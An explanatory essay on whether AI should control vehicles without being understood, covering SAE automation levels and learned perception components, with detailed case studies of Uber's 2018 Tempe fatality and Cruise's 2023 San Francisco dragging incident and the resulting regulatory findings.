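# Giving AI full control of vehicles and other critical tasks without understanding how it behaves

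## What full control means, and what it is to understand a system's behaviour

Automated driving is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the driving on public roads. Carmakers have sold systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision since the mid-2010s. By July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025), companies were also running driverless taxi services in certain cities in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. These systems rely heavily on machine learning, in which engineers supply a program with very many examples and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its output fits them. The resulting software can be very good at its task even when its makers cannot say how it will behave on a street unlike those in the examples. Engineers have tried similar software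 in aircraft and industrial plant.

Whether it is reasonable to let AI control a vehicle or another critical task depends on how much control it has and how well anyone understands its behaviour. People often leave both vague.

### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators describe the amount of control with a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5. The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. SAE defines the driving task as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others, but not choosing where to go. The scale is useful mainly for identifying whether a human must watch the road at each level.

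At levels 1 and 2, the system assists a human driver, who must pay attention. *Driving Automation Definitions*, on the website Newly Possible, states the rule as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A level 2 car steers and sets its speed at the same time, but the driver has to spot whatever the system misses and act at once, without waiting for an alert.

At level 3, the person may look away from the road while the system drives, but must stay awake and fit to drive, and must take over when the system alerts them. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a telephone ring without having listened for it. Level 3 is uncommon, though manufacturers have offered it in select cars since 2021.

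At level 4 the person is a passenger and may sleep. If something breaks, or the car reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle, the system itself has to bring the car to a safe, stable stop, which may be on the shoulder or in its current lane. Level 5 removes the limits of place and weather, and nobody has deployed it. Engineers call systems at levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems.

Full control means that software does the whole driving task while nobody watches the road. People still have some authority over the vehicle, and SAE's committee discourages the word "control" because it can suggest that they have none. A company decides where its cars run and can withdraw them, and its staff may give remote assistance. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed,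 but the software still does all the steering and braking.

Makers design every system from level 1 to level 4 for particular roads, speeds, weather and times. These operating conditions, which engineers call the "operational design domain", matter at least as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a far harder task. At levels 3 and 4 the system must also detect when it is about to leave its operating conditions, so a car that cannot recognise a flooded road may also fail to recognise that it should not be driving there.

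Manufacturers assign a level to their own systems, based on the roles they intend the system and the driver to have. SAE's committee concedes that no complete set of tests could verify a system's level, so the level depends on what the maker designed the system to do. On this scale, a level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the person expected to take over when needed. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to grab the wheel. The public can therefore learn from the label "level 4" that the car is responsible for noticing trouble, but not how well it does so.

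### From sensors to steering

An automated vehicle usually handles driving in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw readings, which perception software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, throttle and braking.

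Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through a scenario that involves perception, prediction, planning and control. A car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step into the road from between two of them. The perception system must detect the pedestrian when perhaps only half a head is visible above a bonnet. The prediction system must account for the chance that the person keeps walking. The planner must slow the car before anything is certain, and the control system must carry out the braking on whatever surface the road has. Errors at one stage affect the later ones, since the planner cannot brake for a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

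Each component in a chain of this kind passes on output that an engineer can read. After an incident, an engineer may find in the log that the pedestrian was never on the list of objects, or was listed with the wrong predicted path. The components can also be of different types. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training, can handle perception while rules that engineers wrote handle planning.

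An end-to-end system replaces some or all of the links with one trained network, or several trained jointly, to turn sensor input into a driving path or directly into control commands. Such a network can use details that a list of objects would leave out, such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder, but it may not produce a list that people can read. Some designs keep readable intermediate outputs, such as a map of detected objects, though the driving path does not necessarily depend on the map.

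### Why learned components resist the usual check

Safety engineers usually check software against a specification. They write down what the vehicle must do, divide that into requirements for each part, write code to meet each requirement, and then test upwards from the parts to the whole. Diagrams of this process form a V. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", a claim that Nolte and colleagues partly dispute.

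The difficulty starts at the top of the V, because nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian". A definition based on two legs and roughly human height leaves out wheelchair users, toddlers, a man bent double under a mattress and a road worker visible only from the waist up in a trench. It also includes a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus. Correcting the definition for these cases brings further exceptions.

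Developers therefore supply labelled examples in place of a definition, but they have few examples of anything rare. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* that training data come mostly from good weather, so performance may drop in bad weather and poor light. Suppose that an event happens once in a million miles and that a fleet has recorded ten million miles. The developer then has about ten examples. Five are used for training and five for testing, and the detector gets all five test examples right. A detector that fails on 45 per cent of such events would still pass all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

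Reading the program does not help much in understanding how a learned model behaves. Nolte and colleagues describe these models as estimators with up to trillions of interacting parameters, too complex for a person to follow without a simplified stand-in. Neural networks can fit almost any pattern because they are nonlinear, but this also means that a slight change in the input can produce a large change in the output.

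Developers can also retrain a system. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 200 people in a test of 10,000 pictures, and the engineers notice that it does very badly on people under umbrellas at night. They add several thousand umbrella pictures to the training data, train the detector again and repeat the test.

| Invented test set | Pictures | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People under umbrellas at night | 50 | 40 | 5 |
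| Wheelchair users at dusk | 50 | 2 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 158 | 133 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 150 |

The umbrella fault has nearly gone and the total error has fallen by a quarter. But the detector now misses six times as many wheelchair users at dusk, although nobody meant to change how it detects them. Training adjusts parameters that all the categories share, and it lowers the total error without regard to where the remaining errors fall. The engineers can see the damage only because somebody thought to count wheelchair users separately. Ordinary software also breaks in unexpected places after a change, so engineers rerun old tests, but they can usually trace which other parts of the code use the lines they altered.

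How much of this is due to machine learning is debatable. Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers blame it for too much, and that much of the difficulty arises because no developer can foresee every situation in the open world, whatever the software. In their parked-car scenario, the underlying error is that nobody specified hidden areas as places where a pedestrian might be, and an entirely hand-written program would have the same gap. They seem right about specification. Hand-written code has no complete definition of a pedestrian either, which is a large part of why developers turned to learning. But the network's opacity, its sensitivity to small changes and its dependence on the make-up of a dataset do come from the learned component, and they make the gap hard to find by inspection.

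### Prediction, explanation and repair

Understanding a system can mean several things, so it is useful to test separately whether the developer can predict what it will do in a given situation, explain afterwards why it did it, and repair it so that a fault does not return.

A system can pass one of these and fail another. Before the retraining, the engineers with the umbrella problem could predict failure quite well, since the detector missed four in five of those pictures, but they didn't know why. The umbrella may have hidden the head, or wet fabric under street lamps may have looked like a parked car. The retraining mostly fixed the fault, but the engineers still couldn't explain it, and they lost some of their ability to predict what the detector would do elsewhere.

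It is also possible to explain a failure that no one could predict. A log may show beyond doubt that the software labelled a person as a plastic bag and planned accordingly, even though no one had foreseen that it could. Such explanations vary in depth. "Perception got the label wrong" identifies which part of the system failed, but not why it gave that label to this person in this light. Engineers can test an explanation by using it to cause the failure on purpose. If they think the detector failed because the person's head was hidden, they can show it people whose heads are hidden by signs or hats and see whether it misses them too.

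A company can also fix a fault without understanding the software any better. If its cars fail in heavy rain, for example, it can keep them off the road when it rains, which may be all that passengers need for the time being.

Predictions also differ in how detailed they are. A developer may be able to predict fairly accurately how many collisions a fleet will have in a year, but not what one car will do at a particular junction. The yearly figure is enough for an insurer, but an engineer deciding whether to let the cars into a new city needs to know a good deal about how a car will behave in particular situations, because the yearly figure came from other streets.

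### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers fail these tests too, and some people conclude that it is unfair to apply them to machines. No examiner can say what a particular seventeen-year-old will do when a ladder falls off the van in front. After a crash, the driver's own account may be "I didn't see him", which explains very little. Nobody can alter a driver so that he never again looks at his phone. States still license people after a short test and then judge them by their driving record. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of 39,345 deaths in US traffic crashes in 2024. If automated systems would kill fewer people, then keeping them off the road until somebody understands them would lead to more deaths.

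Much of this argument is right, and it rules out any demand for complete understanding. But a short driving test works for people partly because the examiner already knows a great deal about them. The examiner can assume that a teenager who can merge and park has also spent years learning what dogs, children and ladders do, while nobody can assume this of a network that merges and parks equally well.

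A flaw in driving software can also affect far more cars than a flaw in one driver, because every car in a fleet may run the same software and have the same blind spot on the same day. A developer can replace that software overnight, whereas a licensed driver's habits change slowly. The Congressional Research Service points out that an updated system may perform differently from earlier versions, which makes a count of crash-free miles weaker evidence about the version now on the road. It adds that driverless services run only in limited areas, so their miles are hard to compare with those of other drivers.

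Despite the objection, it is reasonable to claim that a good safety record could replace understanding if the record were long enough and the software and roads stayed much the same. A large fleet might build such a record for minor collisions fairly quickly. Deaths are far rarer per mile, so a company that wants to expand before its fleet has driven enough miles to establish a record on them must rely on whatever it can predict, explain and repair.

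### Two federal agencies

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can require a manufacturer to recall vehicles. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy, which for software is sometimes a wireless update. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. It has sometimes kept investigating after a recall to find out whether the remedy fixed the fault, which is in effect an official version of the repair test.

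The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates air, rail and road accidents, determines their probable cause and issues recommendations. It does not assign blame or liability, and it cannot order anyone to do anything. Christopher Hart, while chairman of the board, described it in slides as "Not a regulator, can only recommend".

Companies are largely responsible for predicting how their own systems will behave. Manufacturers test and certify their own vehicles, according to NHTSA's website. The federal standards they certify against mostly assume a human driver. A developer may explain why it thinks a driverless system is safe enough in a written argument called a safety case, but most of the evidence in it comes from the developer.

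## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software could not classify

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 struck her at 39 mph and killed her. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car.

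Uber intended the system to operate at level 4 automation on routes it had mapped beforehand. The route that night was an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to trace what the software did between detecting Herzberg and hitting her. The sensors were working, and the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

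### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
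| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. It then planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far across for that to work. The software detected an emergency but delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had begun to slow a little earlier, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

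### Why the predicted path was wrong

The software predicted an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning its past positions. It used the label to assign the object a goal. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was generally given the goal of continuing along it. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

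Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. Herzberg's past positions would have shown that she was walking across the road, but without them the software treated her as stationary. If the label then lasted for another reading, the software used the goal associated with that label to predict that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it classified her as a stationary bicycle, and a tenth of a second later as a bicycle travelling along the left lane.

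The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

Uber's software design did not account for pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, but other people at the company knew that pedestrians do this. Uber trained its test drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so that they would watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Next to the crash site, the strip between the two carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a path, although signs directed people to use the crosswalk.

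### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it did this because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the driver when this delay began.

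If the danger remained after that second, the car would brake, up to the permitted limit, only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. A collision that already required harder braking than permitted was unlikely to become avoidable after another second at nearly the same speed, unless the obstacle moved or the detection was false. So in a real emergency, the car depended almost entirely on its driver.

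A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that removing the one-second delay alone would have helped Herzberg only a little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop (19.3² ÷ 14). It would still have hit her, at about 17 mph if it had reached that level of braking at once, or at 30 mph or more with the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The larger failure was in the preceding four seconds, since the NTSB found that full braking by about two seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of her.

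The Volvo came from the factory with a separate system that could warn a driver about a pedestrian and brake automatically. Whenever Uber's software was driving, it switched this system off. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible. The two radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no way to choose between two sets of commands.

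Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation is not very strong evidence by itself. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove a standard car of the same model and year at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

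### Why the safety driver did not compensate

Uber expected its test drivers to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times with the software in control. During the fatal trip, her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her last such glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed information about the system, but the system's records showed no interaction with the tablet at that time.

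According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but someone watching the road would not have needed to. Expecting a driver to respond within a few seconds is much more reasonable than expecting them to keep watching the road for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

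Researchers call the resulting loss of attention "automation complacency". They have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. People are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails, and owners of driver-assistance cars have the same problem. A test programme that uses a human as its main safeguard can therefore become more dangerous as its software improves, at least until the software is good enough to need no safeguard.

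Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. A second person could have spotted Herzberg or told Vasquez to put her phone away.

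The company could have found out that its drivers were distracted, because each car had a camera facing the driver. But managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even these limited checks caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

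### Who was responsible

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to counter automation complacency, and it attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

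Uber's test unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI-based systems, draws on an earlier analysis of the crash. That analysis also found undue pressure to deliver a working system and a tendency to put normal performance before safety.

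It is debatable whether the driver, Vasquez, belongs at the head of this list. She broke a rule she knew, and she would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe if she had been watching the road. But the NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had made a human its main protection against failures it expected. The finding about Vasquez explains why nobody intervened that night, but the findings about Uber are more useful to anyone designing a test programme, because the same weakness would have remained with a different driver.

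Arizona also relied on the driver. An executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies to give the state a written statement about their safety and legal compliance only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber always had someone inside, so it submitted nothing. NHTSA, the federal regulator, invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these assessments, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plan before allowing tests. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements for tests with a driver.

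Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023) reported that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

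### What Uber could predict, explain and repair

Uber's engineers made several of the important choices deliberately. They delayed braking to avoid false alarms and switched off Volvo's system to avoid interference. The NTSB gives no comparable reason for discarding the tracking history or leaving out jaywalkers, but these were also part of the design. The classifier that chose the labels was probably learned from data, but by the NTSB's account, the car mostly responded to those labels according to rules that people had written and could have read.

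The NTSB's account doesn't suggest that anyone had worked out how these rules would interact. The one-second delay may have seemed tolerable for a hazard that was probably a false alarm or that an alert driver could handle. But the software repeatedly discarded Herzberg's tracking history, so a hazard it had detected more than five seconds earlier became a sudden one, and the rules for sudden hazards prevented hard braking. An engineer could have predicted this sequence on paper by asking what would happen if the label kept changing, but it would have been harder to predict that a person pushing a bicycle would cause such changes.

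The fleet's record gave little warning of the Tempe crash. Between September 2016 and that crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In only two did the Uber car hit something else. One car hit a bent post, and the other hit a parked car after the driver had taken over. Human drivers had also supervised the software throughout, so no one could tell from the record what the software would have done alone.

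The system recorded readable labels and predicted paths, so investigators could explain well what went wrong after the software labelled the pedestrian. They were much less able to explain the labels themselves. In one passage the NTSB links the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk, and in another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. Neither point explains why the software labelled her "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next.

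Uber changed the software's written rules within nine months. The revised software kept an object's history when its label changed, took jaywalkers into account and no longer delayed emergency braking. It also braked to reduce the force of collisions it could not prevent, and could increase its braking force four times as quickly. Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which braking commands should take priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. This suggests the earlier incompatibility was a solvable engineering problem.

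Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault for this crash, although the company ran the test itself. The NTSB notes that the new version included other changes, so the result does not show which change corrected the classification. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. The Tempe car had been travelling at almost 45 mph, and Uber had not shown that the new software would avoid false alarms at that speed.

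## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a driverless car that moved after a collision

Uber's car in Tempe had a driver who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes. By 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Remote assistants in Arizona could advise a car when it sent a request for help, but they did not monitor the cars continuously. On 2 October 2023 another car threw a pedestrian into the path of one of these taxis, which hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

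The most detailed public account is a report by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed it with California's utilities commission, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what the company had told regulators. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's analysis, and Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes the consultancy as known for working with defendants. The times and speeds in Exponent's report are probably sound, since they come mostly from the car's own data, but its judgements about what was avoidable warrant more caution.

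### The collision

At 9:29 p.m. the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green. A woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane, and in that time the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She did get out of its way, but oncoming traffic then blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

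The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. About two seconds after that impact, she landed face down in the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car was about 21 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph. It took half a second to start braking, and it hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it moved forward to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the woman about 20 feet. It could have continued for 100 feet, but her body resisted the car's movement and made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and stopped it 8.8 seconds after the impact, with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

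### Why the software lost track of her

The software had tracked the woman without difficulty for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It was also tracking the Nissan, and nearly two seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman indicated a collision. But the planning software compared each path only with the Cruise car's route. It did not check whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other, so it did not predict that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane.

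Once she was tumbling, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. By then it had also detected something in the road ahead, and it braked for that. Cruise's software treated an unidentified object as a possible person, which was better than Uber's approach of mostly ignoring objects labelled "other".

For the same reason, Exponent concluded that the intermittent labels did not cause the car to move off afterwards. After a collision, the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable person, but it was wrong about where the pedestrian was.

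### Why the car pulled forward

Cruise's software responded to a collision according to its estimated severity, which depended partly on what the car had hit and on which side. If the software had registered a frontal collision with the woman, the car would have made an emergency stop. It registered a side collision instead, which it ranked as less severe, so the car began an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre to get clear of traffic. The designers presumably drew this distinction because a person who has struck the side of a car is less likely to be in front of its wheels.

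The software used the woman's last tracked position to work out which side of the car had hit her. Just before the impact, the car's body hid most of her from the relevant lidar sensors. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the resulting track placed her beside the car.

The second error was in the car's map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it. Because of the wrong label, the software rejected the spot where the car had stopped and drove on to look for another.

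A side camera also showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the developers had not trained it on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. That is plausible, since such pictures are probably rare, but the published parts of Exponent's report do not describe the training data. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

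### A fallback needs a correct picture of the world

The pull-over was meant to be a safe fallback, or "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that SAE's definition of this term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is less than the name implies. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car pulled over much as Cruise had designed it to, but it was acting on wrong positions for the woman and the edge of the lane.

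Cruise's fallback relied on the same tracking and map as ordinary driving, and it used them just after a collision, when the tracking was least reliable. It was not a simple backup that would still work when the rest of the system could not cope. Staying still requires fewer assumptions than moving, but it is not always safe, since a car may stop on a railway crossing. A developer therefore has to ask what must be true for each fallback to be safe, and whether the car can check it at the time. For example, before a car moves off after hitting a person, someone or something has to confirm that the person is not underneath it.

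Cruise staff called the crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unlikely, but it would have been enough to predict that a person hit by a car may end up under it.

The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting people close to or beneath the car. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. According to Cruise, its cars had driven more than five million miles before the collision without a pedestrian injury. Although that record was some evidence that the cars seldom hit people, it provided almost no evidence about how they would behave after a collision with a pedestrian.

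### Do Koopman's conclusions follow?

Koopman combined the timelines from the two reports and drew lessons that both firms had left out of scope. His most practical conclusion is that the car should have waited for a remote assistant before moving. The timing supports him, since remote staff connected within five seconds, though by then the car was already dragging the woman. One of them recalled seeing her flung onto the bonnet. Cruise had faced months of complaints about cars that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suspects that this explains the hurry to clear the lane. But a short wait after a collision would add little to that problem, because collisions are much rarer than other stops.

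But he may expect too much of the remote staff. They described the crash to Cruise as a minor collision, and an assistant who believed that might have approved the pull-over. Waiting for approval would have reliably protected the woman only if the car also had to stay still until someone knew where she was.

Koopman's claim that the car could have avoided hitting her is weaker as he states it, because it depends on the car braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent calculated that the braking command had to come at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is exactly when she landed. The software would have had no time to detect her, and Koopman concedes that some delay may be unavoidable.

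The earlier warning is stronger evidence that the car could have avoided hitting her. The Nissan struck her in view of the car's cameras about two seconds before that deadline, so the car could have stopped if it had begun braking within those two seconds. Exponent writes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its claim that a human would probably have hit her too is more plausible, since drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

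Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while she was in the crosswalk ahead of it, and a rough calculation supports his criticism. If the car had held 5.5 mph for those 2.6 seconds, it would have been about 15 feet further back, assuming it accelerated at a steady rate. It travelled about the same distance between her landing and the start of braking, so it might have stopped before reaching her. It is less clear whether the acceleration was illegal. Koopman calls it inconsistent with California's road rules in one passage and a potential violation in another. The rule he quotes requires drivers to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, which leaves some room for argument.

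His last major point is that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash shows that a safety driver can miss a hazard, so one might not have prevented the first impact. But even a distracted driver would very probably have noticed running over a person and could have kept the car where it was.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3.45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise director told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had heard this before that day's briefings of officials began. According to notes of a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel regarded the movement as the "biggest issue". Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video and answer questions, without pointing out that the car had dragged the woman.

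| Audience | What Cruise provided | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, 3 October | A video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car came to a complete stop | Left out |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials, 3 October | The full video | Discussed |
| NHTSA, 3 October | A meeting at which the video kept failing, and the full video later that day | Not mentioned at the meeting |
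| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 3 October | A video, though the two sides disagree about whether it was the full one | Not mentioned |
| NHTSA, one-day and ten-day reports | Written accounts of the crash | Left out |
| NHTSA, 30-day report, early November | A revised account | Included |

Connection problems may explain part of what went wrong in the meetings, but not the written reports. NHTSA instructs companies to report what happened after a crash as well as before and during it. Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. But the deputy general counsel approved the first report on the same day she had identified the car's movement as the biggest issue.

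Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

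### The consequences

On 24 October 2023, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It gave two reasons. The car's behaviour raised doubts about how others in the fleet would respond to incidents involving pedestrians, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Koopman thinks officials arguably acted more because they felt duped than because of the crash itself. Cruise's records of its later meetings show that officials were angry, but under the order the car's behaviour was also a sufficient reason for the suspension. Days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

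In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update, which it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. A developer can do this by adding a more cautious rule about when to move, without making the software better at locating a person under the car. This kind of fix may prevent another dragging, but the software's weakness in tracking people could still cause problems in other manoeuvres.

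Vogt resigned, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine under its agreement with prosecutors. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December and moved the work into driver assistance for private cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

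### Why the regulators could not judge for themselves

Before its meeting on 3 October, NHTSA asked whether the software or a remote assistant could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. According to Cruise's notes, an official asked at the meeting whether remote staff could detect this, and then whether the sensors could. A Cruise director answered yes to both. A camera had recorded the pedestrian's legs, but the software had not recognised that a person was trapped and the car had driven on, so the second answer could easily give officials the wrong idea of what the car could do.

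More candour from Cruise would have solved only part of the problem. When NHTSA's staff watched the full video, they noticed that the car moved. But they could not have learned from any video that the software had registered a side collision or that its map had a mislabelled lane edge. Those facts were in Cruise's logs, collision rules and map. Exponent, working with Cruise's data and software tools, set them out in a report dated December, and said it could not guarantee that the material was accurate or complete.

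A regulator in this position can check whether a company has an explanation but cannot easily check whether it is right. To do that, it would need the logs, staff who can interpret them, and a way to run the software through the same collision with small variations. Before it would consider restoring the permits, the DMV asked Cruise itself to analyze the root cause and show how it had tested its changes.

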